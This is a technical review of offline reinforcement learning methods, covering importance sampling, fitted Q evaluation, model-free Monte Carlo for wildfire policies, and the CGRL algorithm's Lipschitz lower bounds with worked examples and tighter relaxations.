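An older approach uses only complete recorded histories and changes how much each one counts. If b(u|x) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action u in state x, and h(u|x) is the same probability for the new policy, importance sampling multiplies the return of each history by

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{h(u_t|x_t)}{b(u_t|x_t)}$$

and averages the results over all histories. Histories that the new policy would be more likely to produce count for more. The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and it sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take. It needs no distance, no Lipschitz constants and no regression.

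The variance of this estimate can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, because each history's weight is a product of one probability ratio per decision. Suppose doctors choose among the four HIV treatments with equal probability, and the new policy always picks one specific treatment in each state. A history of ten decisions has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, if it agrees with the new policy throughout, and a weight of zero otherwise. Only about one history in a million agrees, so with thirty patients the estimate is almost certainly zero. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) avoids this exponential growth by estimating how often the new policy would reach each state at each step, instead of reweighting whole sequences of actions. The method depends on estimating those frequencies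 well.

Even ordinary importance sampling can be a good choice when few decisions need reweighting. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version of it for short problems with discrete actions, based on a gridworld test with about eight weighted choices per run.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight environments and found none that was best overall. The best importance sampling method came within 10% of the most accurate estimator in only 4.7% of conditions, against 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation. Importance sampling did best with short horizons and similar policies, and did worse when the behaviour policy's probabilities were poorly estimated. These probabilities usually have to be estimated for doctors, who don't write down the probability of each prescription.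 Fitted Q evaluation did better with small datasets and very different policies, but it failed when the regression couldn't represent the true values, for example because the recorded state left out something important.

Doubly robust methods start from the fitted estimate and use importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded steps. One such method, which uses the correction for part of each history and fitted Q evaluation for the rest, ranked near the top in 30% of conditions. It was most useful when the regression was badly wrong.

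More recent results are just as mixed. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) tested several estimators on simulated robots and two simpler control tasks. Importance sampling had a lower error than fitted Q evaluation on four of the five tasks. On the hopping robot, its advantage almost disappeared as the horizon grew from 128 steps to 1,000, the longest tested. The logarithm of its error rose from −3.82 to −0.81, while that of fitted Q evaluation rose from −2.23 to −0.69.

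A low error doesn't guarantee that policies are ranked correctly, which matters when choosing between them. On a pendulum task, the rank correlation between estimated and true returns was 0.89 for fitted Q evaluation and −0.60 for importance sampling, which therefore tended to rank worse policies higher. On a running robot, it was −0.03 for fitted Q evaluation and 0.57 for importance sampling. An analyst who can't run the policies has no direct way to find out which method ranks them better. Goli and colleagues' own method, which joins short stretches generated by a learned model, gave the best result on 11 of 15 measures, but they did not test model-free Monte Carlo.

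### Wildfires

The most ambitious use of model-free Monte Carlo so far is in forestry. When lightning starts a fire in a US National Forest, managers must decide whether to fight it or let it burn. Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues (2013) studied how letting a fire burn can remove fuel and so reduce the cost of fighting later ones. Their simulator takes up to seven hours to run one 100-year trajectory, which is too slow for comparing many policies.

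McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*, ran the simulator once for each of 360 policies and then joined the stored transitions to imitate new policies. The landscape has about a million pixels with 13 variables each, so it is practically impossible to find a stored record similar to the complete state. They instead matched records on seven summary measures, such as tree height and the amount of high-fuel land, and required the year to match.

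The distance also excludes the weather and the location of the lightning strike. Neither depends on the landscape or on earlier decisions, so the weather stored with one record is as good a random draw as any other. After switching to a record with a similar landscape, the algorithm uses that record's weather and computes the policy's action under that weather.

This creates a problem if the stored action differs from the one the new policy takes. Searching only for records with the new policy's action would make the selection depend on the weather again. If the stored policies mostly fought fires in dangerous weather, the records of fires left to burn would come mostly from mild days, and letting fires burn would look safer than it is. McGregor and colleagues therefore simulated both actions at every stored decision, under the same weather. A hospital can't do this, because its records show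 only the treatment each patient received.

The tests compared the median forecasts of 20 quantities, such as burned area and firefighting costs, with 30 runs of the full simulator. For a policy similar to the stored ones, every method did well, even picking stored trajectories at random, so that test did little to distinguish the methods. A policy that fought every fire in the upper half of the map was harder to forecast. The original estimator did not improve with more data, while the revised one quickly became accurate as data was added. A version without the extra simulated actions became as accurate as the revised one at about 40,000 transitions.

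McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) used the revised estimator in a companion paper, *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, to search for good policies under four sets of priorities, including those of timber companies and home owners. They then ran each chosen policy at least 50 times in the full simulator. All the estimates were too high, as one would expect after picking the policy with the highest noisy score.

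McGregor and colleagues still consider the estimates valid because each fell between the lower and upper quartiles of the simulated returns. This test is easy to pass because the quartiles describe the spread of single runs, and the average of 50 runs is known far more precisely. If the returns were normally distributed, an estimate could be almost five standard errors from the average and still pass. The bias bound doesn't establish that the estimates are valid either, because it requires a policy that changes smoothly with the state, and these policies switch at fixed thresholds between fighting a fire and letting it burn.

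## Computing an action sequence with a guaranteed return

Model-free Monte Carlo may overestimate the return. In a deterministic system, recorded transitions can provide a lower bound on the return, as long as two Lipschitz constants are right. *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) presents a planning algorithm based on this bound. It looks for the actions with the highest guaranteed return, whereas fitted Q iteration looks for those with the highest predicted return.

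The algorithm works in a narrower setting than fitted Q iteration. The system must have no random disturbances and a finite set of actions. The analyst must also supply L_f and L_ρ, the limits on how fast the next state and the reward can change as the state changes. The algorithm returns only an open-loop policy, a sequence of actions fixed in advance from a given starting state.

### What a jump can cost

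As in the bias bound for model-free Monte Carlo, a difference in the state can grow at every step. Here the actions are fixed in advance, so no policy reacts to the difference and the growth factor is just L_f. If two copies of the system start a distance δ apart and receive the same N actions, their returns can differ by at most L_Q(N)δ, where

$$L_Q(N) = L_\rho\left(1 + L_f + L_f^2 + \dots + L_f^{N-1}\right).$$

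Now take a planned sequence of actions and an artificial trajectory whose records contain those actions in that order. The system starts in x₀, but the first record starts somewhere else. Moving the start to that record changes the return by at most L_Q(T) times the distance. From there the first step involves no guesswork, because the file contains both the reward and the state y that followed. T − 1 steps remain, starting from y. The next record starts at some distance from y, so the same argument applies with L_Q(T − 1), and it repeats until the last record. The return J of the planned actions therefore satisfies

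$$J(x_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[r^{\,l_t} - L_Q(T-t)\,\big\|y^{\,l_{t-1}} - x^{\,l_t}\big\|\Big], \qquad y^{\,l_{-1}} = x_0,$$

where l_t is the number of the record at step t. Each join costs the length of the jump times a factor that is largest at the beginning, when a small difference has the most time to grow. Adding the penalties instead of subtracting them gives an upper bound.

The proof uses only the records and the two constants. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues point out in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the bound therefore holds in every compatible environment. These are the environments whose dynamics and reward function agree with the data and the constants, and they include the real system.

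Every artificial trajectory with the right actions gives a valid lower bound, so the analyst can keep the highest. The highest of several true lower bounds can still be trusted, unlike the highest of several noisy estimates. Without random disturbances, the algorithm can also reuse records freely.

### An example with four records

The following example is constructed, with a single state variable and numbers small enough to check by hand. Both Lipschitz constants are 1, the horizon is two steps and the system starts in state 0, so L_Q(2) is 2 and L_Q(1) is 1. The file contains two records of each action:

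| Action | State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A | 1.1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3 | 5.0 |

If we predict each reward from the nearest record of the same action, every A gives 1 and every B gives 3. The sequence BB then looks best, with a return of 6, although nobody has tried B anywhere near state 0. The lower bound subtracts a penalty for that distance:

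| Sequence | Predicted return | Penalty, first jump | Penalty, second jump | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| AB | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| BA | 4 | 4.0 | 1.9 | −1.9 |
| BB | 6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For AB, the penalty for the first jump, from 0 to 0.1, is 2 × 0.1. The record that starts at 0.1 ends in state 1.0, and the nearest record of B starts in 2.0, so the penalty for the second jump is 1 × 1.0. For BB, the penalty for the first jump alone is 2 × 2. AB has the highest bound, so the cautious algorithm returns it.

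However, the bound for BB is lower than it needs to be. The first B gives at least 1 and leads to a state between 1 and 5. Every such state is within 1 of a record of B, so the second B gives at least 2. BB therefore has an exact worst case of 3.0, slightly better than AB's 2.8. The algorithm does not find this value because it must fix one record for the second step in advance, whereas the argument for 3.0 uses whichever record is closer to the state reached. Its answer has a valid guarantee, but not always the highest one the data support.

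### Searching all the trajectories

There are nᵀ possible artificial trajectories, far too many to try one by one. Fonteneau and colleagues' algorithm, CGRL (for "cautious generalisation" and "reinforcement learning"), finds the best one without listing them all.

The search can be drawn as a graph with T columns, each containing all n records. An arrow leads from every record i in one column to every record j in the next, and its value is the reward of j minus the penalty for jumping from the end of i to the start of j. A route from x₀ through all the columns is an artificial trajectory, and the total value of its arrows is its lower bound. The plan is the sequence of actions along the route with the highest total. Finding that route is a longest-path problem, which the paper describes as a shortest-path problem by reversing the signs.

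CGRL solves this with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method that works backwards from the last column. In the example, it first asks what the best last step would be after each record:

- After the A record that ends in 1.0, the best continuation is B from 2.0, worth 3 − 1 = 2.
- After the A record that ends in 2.0, it is the same B record, now worth the full 3 because there is no jump.
- After either B record, the best continuation is a B worth 2.

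The algorithm then adds the first step. Starting with the A record at 0.1 gives 1 − 0.2 + 2 = 2.8. The A record at 1.1 has a better continuation but a longer first jump, and gives 1 − 2.2 + 3 = 1.8. The two B records give 1.0 and −3.0.

Each column requires comparing every record with every other, so the amount of computation grows with n²T. This is far less than nᵀ but still heavy for large files. With 60,000 transitions, as in the HIV study, each step of the horizon would take 3.6 billion comparisons. Fonteneau and colleagues suggest reducing the file to the records that matter for the given starting state, but leave the method to later work.

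The pseudocode in Fonteneau and colleagues' later paper on artificial trajectories uses the starting state only at the end, so one run of the computationally intensive backward pass works for any number of starting states. Each new starting state takes only n further comparisons.

A related version of the bound evaluates a given state-dependent policy, using the same distance and constants as model-free Monte Carlo. This version requires the policy to be smooth. One advantage of open-loop planning is that a fixed sequence of actions does not have to meet this requirement.

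### When the plan is optimal

As the data become denser, the bound approaches the true return. To see why, follow the real trajectory of some sequence of actions and, at each step, pick the nearest record of the right action. It starts within α* of the real state, where α* is the sample dispersion. Each reward is then wrong by at most L_ρα*, and each jump is at most (1 + L_f)α* long. Adding up these errors gives

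$$J - B \;\le\; C\alpha^*, \qquad C = T L_\rho + (1+L_f)\sum_{N=1}^{T} L_Q(N),$$

where B is the highest lower bound for that sequence.

To prove the convergence theorem, let ε be the gap between the best possible return and the return of the best suboptimal sequence. If Cα* is smaller than ε, CGRL must return an optimal sequence, because an optimal sequence has a lower bound above the best return minus ε, while any other sequence has a true return, and therefore a lower bound, at or below that level.

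An analyst cannot check this condition from the file, because ε depends on the unknown returns. The condition is also very demanding. In the four-record example, if states range from 0 to 5, then C is 8 and α* is 3.9, because state 5 is that far from any record of A. Under the theorem, a bound could therefore lie 31 below the true return. The actual bounds are much tighter, because CGRL penalises only the jumps on one particular route, and an empty region elsewhere adds no penalty. The penalties for AB total 1.2, so its return lies between 2.8 and 5.2.

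Another theorem shows that if the file contains transitions that fit together exactly into an optimal trajectory from x₀, CGRL returns an optimal sequence, however sparse the rest of the file is. All the jumps on that trajectory have length zero, so its bound equals the best possible return. The sequence CGRL selects has a bound at least as high, and its true return can't be below its bound. Fitted Q iteration doesn't have this property.

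The same reasoning applies to trajectories that are merely good. If the file contains a complete run from x₀ with a return of 80, CGRL's plan returns at least 80. So in a deterministic system, CGRL also meets the standard of safe policy improvement relative to the best recorded run from the same state. But with continuous measurements, two runs almost never start in the same state. If the recorded run started at distance δ from x₀, the guaranteed return is only 80 − L_Q(T)δ.

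### The robot and the puddle

Fonteneau and colleagues compared CGRL with fitted Q iteration on a variant of the puddle world, a test problem that Sutton introduced in 1996. A robot takes 25 steps on a plane, each moving it 0.1 up, down, left or right. The reward depends only on the robot's position. It peaks near 32 at the goal, (1, 1), and drops sharply along two crossing strips, one horizontal and one vertical, which form the puddle. A single step in the middle of one strip gives a reward of about -450, enough to cancel the reward from 14 steps at the goal. The robot starts at (0.35, 0.65), in a corner between the strips, so it has to go around the end of one of them to reach the goal without crossing the puddle.

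The full dataset records all four actions at every point on a 203 by 203 grid covering everything the robot could reach, for a total of 164,836 transitions. To make the second dataset, the researchers deleted every transition that started in the puddle, which covers only about 0.5% of the grid. Fitted Q iteration used an ensemble of extremely randomised trees with default settings.

With the full data, both methods took the robot round the puddle and collected similar returns. With the puddle records missing, CGRL still took it round, but fitted Q iteration took it straight through. The trees had estimated the missing values from the surrounding area, where the rewards are unremarkable, so the shorter route looked better. Fonteneau and colleagues expect that other methods based on averaging would probably do the same.

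This experiment is more a demonstration than a test, because it has one starting point and the researchers removed data from only one region, the dangerous one. If they had instead removed the records of a second goal with a higher reward, CGRL would have avoided that goal too, and fitted Q iteration might have found it by chance. Caution helps when missing records tend to mean bad outcomes. That is often a fair assumption about data from skilled people. For example, a doctor's records contain few examples of doses that the doctor considered dangerous.

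### A guarantee of minus 1.2 million

CGRL also computed a lower bound for its route, which Fonteneau and colleagues describe as "rather conservative". The settings in the paper's appendix show how conservative. The system is x + u, so L_f is 1 and L_Q(N) is simply N times L_ρ. For L_ρ the researchers used 1.3742 million. The starting point lies exactly in the centre of a grid cell, 0.0174 from the nearest records, so the first jump costs

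$$25 \times 1{,}374{,}200 \times 0.0174 \approx 600{,}000.$$

The later jumps are tiny. A step of 0.1 is just over four grid cells, so the robot lands 0.0015 from a recorded point each time. Multiplied by the same constant, these 24 jumps lower the guaranteed return by about another 600,000. The guaranteed return is therefore about −1.2 million. In this problem, the goal can contribute at most 800, and even a robot that spent all 25 steps in the worst spot of the puddle would lose only about 16,000.

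Much of this comes from a needlessly large L_ρ. The slopes of the three bell-shaped terms in the reward add up to less than 17,600, so 17,600 would also have been valid and would have raised the guarantee to about −15,000, which is still useless. The convergence theorem doesn't explain the good route either, because on the full grid Cα* is about 16 million, roughly a thousand times the largest possible difference between two returns.

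The ranking of routes was nevertheless right. On the full grid, every sensible route makes the same unavoidable small jumps and so has the same penalty of 1.2 million, which means the ranking among them depends on the recorded rewards. Using a record one grid cell further away than necessary adds about 30,000 to the penalty even at the last step, more than the rewards of a whole run could offset. In effect, CGRL first finds the routes with the shortest jumps and then picks the one with the highest rewards. It rejects any route through the hole because such a route needs longer jumps. It would also do so with the smaller constant, since an early jump of 0.05 out of the hole would add about 20,000 to the penalty.

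Earlier researchers obtained similar behaviour by attaching a large negative reward to any trajectory that left the well-covered area. CGRL derives the size of that penalty from the constants instead of inventing it, which makes the total a guarantee. In the puddle world, though, an invented penalty would probably have produced the same route.

Small changes to the data could have made the guarantee exact. A grid with a spacing of 0.025 that passes through the starting point needs only 201 by 201 points to contain every possible 25-step path. All the jumps would have had length zero, so the bound would have equalled the true return. For this kind of guarantee, having records that start where others end matters more than the number of records.

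### Where the constants come from

The guarantee depends on L_f and L_ρ. The papers on CGRL assume that the analyst knows these constants and give no procedure for finding them. They needn't be the smallest valid constants, but larger ones lower the guarantee, as in the puddle example.

Estimating the Lipschitz constants from the file, by taking the largest ratio between a difference in rewards and the distance between the two states, can give values that are far too low. Fonteneau and colleagues use a similar comparison, but to decide whether a new transition would be compatible with the old ones. In the four-record example, both A records have a reward of 1 and both B records have a reward of 3, so the estimate of L_ρ is zero. All the penalties disappear, and CGRL picks BB with a supposed guarantee of 6. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor wouldn't help, because it would still be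 zero.

The puddle has a milder form of the same problem. Deleting the puddle records removes the data from the places where the reward changes fastest, so an estimate from the remaining data would be too low. In general, the ratio can be wrong in the regions that the file doesn't cover, which is where CGRL depends on it most.

An engineer may be able to derive the constants from a machine's equations instead, but a doctor probably couldn't state how fast a patient's next state can change with the current one, especially as a single distance has to combine quantities with different units, such as cell counts and virus levels. A global constant also has to fit the steepest part of the state space, so one sharp threshold raises the penalty for every jump, including jumps in regions where little changes.

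In *Towards Min Max Generalization*, Fonteneau and colleagues propose extending the method to other assumptions, such as Hölder continuity, which limits differences by a power of the distance and so allows steeper changes between nearby states. More recently, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling study agents that can't always observe their rewards and may wrongly extrapolate them from the states where they can. Their cautious method includes uncertainty about the rewards in what the agent learns.

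### Long horizons

If L_f exceeds 1, the penalties grow exponentially with the number of steps remaining. With 25 steps remaining and L_ρ equal to 1, the penalty for a jump of 0.01 is 0.25 if L_f is 1, about 1 if L_f is 1.1, and about 505 if L_f is 1.5. Systems with L_f above 1 are common. They include any unstable system and any system that amplifies small differences, even in just one part of its state space.

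Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that these factors multiply only the jumps that the chosen route actually makes. If the records nearly join up, the guarantee can be good even over a long horizon, and it can be good for one starting state when much of the state space is empty. They contrast this with a bound that one can derive for fitted Q iteration with kernel averages,

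$$J \;\ge\; \hat{Q}_T(x_0, u_0) - (C_1 T + C_2 T^2)\,\alpha^*,$$

where u₀ is the policy's first action. That bound charges for the largest hole in the data wherever the policy goes, and C₁ and C₂ tend to be large.

The reply is correct, and the four-record example supports it, but the data requirement can be severe. In the puddle world, where L_f is only 1, a record would have to start within 0.00000003 of the robot's position for the first jump to lower the bound by less than one unit of return. In a later paper on the same problem, Fonteneau and colleagues call their CGRL bound very conservative when the data cover parts of the state space poorly, and they develop bounds that are never lower.

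### Random outcomes and fixed plans

CGRL treats every record as an exact measurement of what an action does. If outcomes are partly random, a lucky record can make a lower bound too high, and searching for the highest bound favours such records. The highest bound is sure to be valid only if all the bounds are. Suppose the example's file also contained a record of A at state 0.11 that happened to give a reward of 5 and led to 1.01. CGRL would use it for the first step and report a lower bound of nearly 7 on the return.

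Rewards of 1 and 5 in states only 0.01 apart imply an L_ρ of at least 400, which an alert analyst might notice. In noisy data, such pairs become more frequent and more extreme as the dataset grows, so the Lipschitz assumption breaks down when it was supposed to become more useful. This matters for medicine, the application that motivated the work, because two patients with the same measurements often respond differently to the same drug. In a poster about treatment planning, Fonteneau and colleagues applied CGRL to one simulated HIV patient who missed his medication about once every eight days, and compared the resulting schedule with the patient's own. This preliminary check avoids the difficulty because it uses a single patient governed by fixed equations. The poster lists random systems as a direction for future work.

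In a deterministic system with a known initial state, fixing all the actions in advance doesn't lower the best achievable return. The actions determine everything that follows, so a policy that reacts to the state can't do better than the best fixed sequence. The disadvantage appears when the real state differs slightly from the predicted one, because a fixed sequence doesn't adjust to the difference.

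Fonteneau and colleagues suggest recomputing the plan at every step from the state reached, as many industrial controllers do. Recomputing can't lower the guarantee if each new plan covers only the steps that remain. Suppose the first record started at distance δ from x₀. The real reward is then at most L_ρδ lower than the recorded one, and the real next state is at most L_fδ from the recorded one, which lowers the bound on the remaining steps by at most L_fL_Q(T − 1)δ. These two maximum losses add up to L_Q(T)δ, the penalty already subtracted in the original bound.

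Recomputing can also raise the guarantee. In the example, suppose the first A gives a reward of 0.95 and leads to state 1.05. The nearest record of B is now 0.95 away, so the second step guarantees 2.05. The total guarantee rises from 2.8 to 3.0. The update requires only one comparison per record because the backward pass is already complete.

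## Tightening the guarantee with optimisation methods

In the four-record example, CGRL guaranteed a return of only 1.0 for the sequence BB, although the same records and constants rule out anything below 3.0. A better calculation can close that gap without more data. Fonteneau and colleagues had already stated the exact problem in *Towards Min Max Generalization*, and from 2012 they used methods from operations research to get closer to its solution.

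### The worst compatible environment

The exact problem is to choose the actions whose return is highest in the worst compatible environment, with dynamics f′ and reward function ρ′:

$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\;\;\min_{(f',\rho')\ \text{compatible}}\; J_{f',\rho'}(u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}).$$

The inner minimum is the best possible guarantee for a fixed sequence, because any higher number would exceed the return in at least one environment that the data don't rule out.

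A search over all functions on a continuous space looks hopeless, but a run of T steps uses the dynamics and the reward function at only T points. It is therefore enough to search over the states x̂ and rewards r̂ along the run, provided that some compatible environment produces them. Kirszbraun's extension theorem, a classical result about Lipschitz functions, makes this easy to check. If no two of the given points violate the Lipschitz constant, a function with that constant passes through all of them. The inner problem becomes

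$$\min_{\hat x,\,\hat r}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r_t \qquad\text{with } \hat x_0 = x_0,$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
|\hat r_t - r^l| &\le L_\rho\|\hat x_t - x^l\| && \text{for every record } l \text{ with } u^l = u_t,\\
\|\hat x_{t+1} - y^l\| &\le L_f\|\hat x_t - x^l\| && \text{for every record } l \text{ with } u^l = u_t,\\
|\hat r_t - \hat r_{t'}| &\le L_\rho\|\hat x_t - \hat x_{t'}\| && \text{whenever } u_t = u_{t'},\\
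\|\hat x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t'+1}\| &\le L_f\|\hat x_t - \hat x_{t'}\| && \text{whenever } u_t = u_{t'}.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraints in the first two lines compare the imagined run with the records, while those in the last two compare steps within the run and matter only if the plan repeats an action. For a patient with six measurements and a plan of ten steps, the search covers 64 numbers, made up of ten rewards and six measurements for each of the nine unknown states.

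The third line turns out to be unnecessary, as Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues prove in *Généralisation Min Max pour l'Apprentissage par Renforcement Batch et Déterministe*. In the worst case, each reward drops to the lowest value that the records allow,

$$\hat r_t = \max_{l:\,u^l=u_t}\big[r^l - L_\rho\|\hat x_t - x^l\|\big].$$

This expression can't change faster than L_ρ as the state moves, so any two rewards computed from it satisfy the third line, and we only need to find the states.

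### Why an ordinary search is unsafe

Numerical optimisers are reliable on convex problems, where any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed and every local minimum is global. This problem isn't convex, because a reward can be low only if the state is far from the records. In the example, a record shows that B gives 3 in state 2. A reward of 2 is compatible with that record in states 1 and 3, but not in state 2, which is halfway between them.

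An optimiser can therefore stop at a local minimum and report a false guarantee. In the example sequence BA, B gives at least 1 and leads to a state between 1 and 5. The records of A are at 0.1 and 1.1. A search that begins near state 1 stops at 1, because the lower bound on A's reward rises as the state moves towards the record at 1.1. A gives at least 0.9 at state 1, so the search reports a guaranteed total of 1.9. The worst state is 5, where A may give as little as −2.9, so the true worst case for BA is −1.9.

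Fonteneau and colleagues considered only relaxations, because an overestimate of the minimum can't serve as a guarantee. A relaxation drops or weakens some constraints. This can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the result is always a valid lower bound.

### Two steps

Much of the work concerns plans with two steps, which also matter in practice because many clinical trials have two stages of treatment. With the third line gone, the first reward depends only on the known starting state:

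$$\hat r_0 = \max_{l:\,u^l=u_0}\big[r^l - L_\rho\|x_0 - x^l\|\big].$$

The second step is then a separate problem, which is to find the possible next state where the second reward can be lowest. Each record of the first action confines the next state to a ball around y^l with radius L_f‖x₀ − x^l‖, so the state must lie where all these balls overlap.

For BB, the record at 2 limits the next state to between 1 and 5. The record at 4 allows anything from 1 to 9, so it doesn't narrow this range. The second reward could be as low as 2, in states 1, 3 and 5. The first reward is at least 1, so the worst case is 3.0, as already found.

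### Why no fast exact method is likely

With one measurement, the balls are intervals and the answer can be worked out in a few lines. The second step is NP-hard when there are many measurements, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

The proof by Fonteneau and colleagues needs only one record of the second action. The worst state is then the point of the overlap farthest from that record. They show that this question can encode integer programming, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a list of linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients, integer programming asks whether they have a solution in which every variable is 0 or 2. (The usual version has 0 and 1, which is equivalent.)

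Place the record at (1, …, 1) in d dimensions and ask whether the overlap contains a point x with

$$\sum_{j}(x_j-1)^2 \ge d.$$

Now add 2d balls with squared radius d + 3. Their centres are the point (1, …, 1) with one coordinate changed to 0 or to 2. If coordinate k of the centre is 0, the ball requires

$$\sum_{j\ne k}(x_j-1)^2 + x_k^2 \le d+3.$$

Subtracting the first inequality from this one leaves 2x_k − 1 ≤ 3, so x_k is at most 2. The same argument, applied to the ball whose centre has a 2 in that position, gives x_k ≥ 0. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 2, the squared distance from (1, …, 1) is at most d, and it equals d only if every coordinate is 0 or 2. The points that satisfy all the inequalities are therefore the corners of a cube, which are the candidate solutions of the integer program.

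Each inequality of the integer program becomes one more ball, so large that its surface is almost flat where it cuts the cube. The ball contains the corners that satisfy the inequality and excludes the rest. A fast method for finding the farthest point in the overlap of the balls could therefore be used to solve any integer program.

The number of variables in the integer program becomes the number of measurements in the state, so the difficulty arises with high-dimensional states. The 2012 abstract describes the whole min max problem as NP-hard, but in *Lipschitz Robust Control from Off-Policy Trajectories*, Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues claim this only for the inner minimum. Finding the best sequence might be easy even if computing its guarantee is hard, but an analyst who wants a guarantee still has to compute it.

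### Keeping one record per step

The simplest relaxation of the second step keeps one record of the first action, which gives one ball, and one record of the second action. The worst state is then the point of the ball farthest from the second record. It lies on the straight line from that record through the centre of the ball, on the far side. Optimisation researchers call the search for the extreme of a quadratic function within a ball a trust-region problem, and here the solution has a closed form:

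$$\hat r_1 = r^{k} - L_\rho\,\|y^{l} - x^{k}\| - L_\rho L_f\,\|x_0 - x^{l}\|,$$

where l is the record of the first action and k that of the second. Every pair of records gives a valid bound, so the analyst tries all pairs and keeps the highest.

This differs from the CGRL bound only in that CGRL must use the same record to bound the first reward and to predict the next state, whereas the trust-region bound can use a different record for each. If the system in the example started in state 0.3, the record of A at 0.1 would give the better bound on the first reward, 0.8, and the record at 1.1 would give the better bound on what follows, 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The trust-region bound for AB combines them and reaches 3.0, which is also the exact worst case. The best total CGRL can reach with a single record is 2.6.

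From the actual starting state, 0, the extra freedom does not change the bound for BB. The record at 2 gives the best bound on both rewards, 1 for the first and 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 for the second, so the total stays at 1.0. The totals with and without the extra freedom are also equal whenever the file contains only one record of the first action.

### Weighing all the records together

Lagrangian relaxation keeps every constraint but enforces them less strictly. It adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by a weight of at least zero, and then minimises without any constraints:

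$$\max_{\lambda,\mu\ge 0}\;\min_{\hat x,\hat r}\;\; \hat r + \sum_k \mu_k\big[(\hat r - r^k)^2 - L_\rho^2\|\hat x - x^k\|^2\big] + \sum_l \lambda_l\big[\|\hat x - y^l\|^2 - L_f^2\|x_0 - x^l\|^2\big].$$

The brackets are zero or negative for any state and reward that satisfy the constraints, so the added terms never raise the value there. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the second reward for any choice of weights. The relaxation maximises this bound over the weights. Fonteneau and colleagues credit the idea to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov.

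For fixed weights, the inner problem minimises a quadratic function. This function has a minimum only if the λ weights are large enough to offset the negative squares that come with the μ weights, and in that case a formula gives the solution. The remaining problem is to search over the weights, one for each record of either action. This search is a conic quadratic program, a type of convex problem that interior-point methods solve in polynomial time.

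The trust-region bound is a special case in which every weight is zero except those of one pair of records. Fonteneau and colleagues prove this by giving the two weights explicitly. Choosing among all possible weights can't do worse, so the bounds always come in the same order:

$$B_{\text{CGRL}} \;\le\; B_{\text{trust-region}} \;\le\; B_{\text{Lagrangian}} \;\le\; B_{\text{exact}} \;\le\; J.$$

Since CGRL's bound approaches the true return J as the data become denser, all the others do too.

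For BB, the best weights treat the two records of B equally in the second step. Averaging their constraints gives

$$(\hat r-3)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\big[(\hat x-2)^2+(\hat x-4)^2\big] \;=\; (\hat x-3)^2+1 \;\le\; 5,$$

because the next state is at most 2 away from state 3. The second reward is therefore at least 3 − √5, or about 0.76, and the bound for BB is 4 − √5, or about 1.76.

No other weights give a higher bound. If the next state is 1 half of the time and 5 the other half, its average squared distance from both state 2 and state 4 is 5, so a reward of 3 − √5 satisfies every constraint on average. A weighted sum of squares can't distinguish this mixture from a real state, but the exact method can, because the system must be in either state 1 or state 5, and each is within 1 of a record.

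### A loose bound can change the plan

The bounds for all four sequences are:

| Sequence | CGRL | Trust-region | Lagrangian | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| AB | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| BA | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| BB | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 3.0 |

For AB, the first reward is at least 0.9 and the next state lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The nearest record of B is at 2, so the second reward is at least 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. The exact bound on the total is therefore 2.8. CGRL gives the same value, so the two relaxations, whose bounds lie between CGRL's and the exact one, must also give 2.8.

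The exact rule therefore picks BB, whereas CGRL and both relaxations pick AB. The Lagrangian bound closes more than a third of the gap for BB, but not enough to change the decision. Loose bounds don't change the ranking if they are equally loose for every sequence. This was nearly true in the puddle world, where every sensible route had the same huge penalty, but in this example the bounds are loose only for BB. They favour sequences whose worst case is determined by a single chain of records over those whose worst case depends on several records together.

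The planner loses only 0.2 of guaranteed return here. In general, the loss can't exceed the gap between the exact worst-case return and the computed bound for the sequence with the highest exact worst-case return. That gap is 2.0 for CGRL and about 1.24 for the Lagrangian relaxation. This limit applies only to guaranteed return, and AB may well have the higher return in the real system.

When the state is high-dimensional, an analyst can't compute the exact worst-case return but can bound it from both sides. The Lagrangian method gives a lower bound, and the return of any compatible run found by an ordinary local search gives an upper bound. Fonteneau and colleagues dismiss upper bounds on the worst case as irrelevant. They can't serve as guarantees, but if the upper bound is only slightly above the Lagrangian bound, a better method could tighten the guarantee very little.

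### A small benchmark

Fonteneau and colleagues compared the three computable bounds on a system with two state variables and two actions, 0 and 0.1. The action 0.1 adds about 0.314 to both variables, and the action 0 leaves them unchanged. Both variables start at 0.5772, and the reward is their sum. The files contained 2i² transitions for i from 1 to 15, so their sizes ranged from 2 to 450. In one experiment, the transitions formed a regular grid over the unit square. In the other, the researchers drew 100 random files of each size.

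The bounds ranked in the predicted order. On the random files, the Lagrangian bound was on average much tighter than the other two, while the trust-region bound was very close to CGRL's. The sequences that maximised the three bounds had equal returns on the grids, but on the random files those chosen with the Lagrangian bound had higher returns on average.

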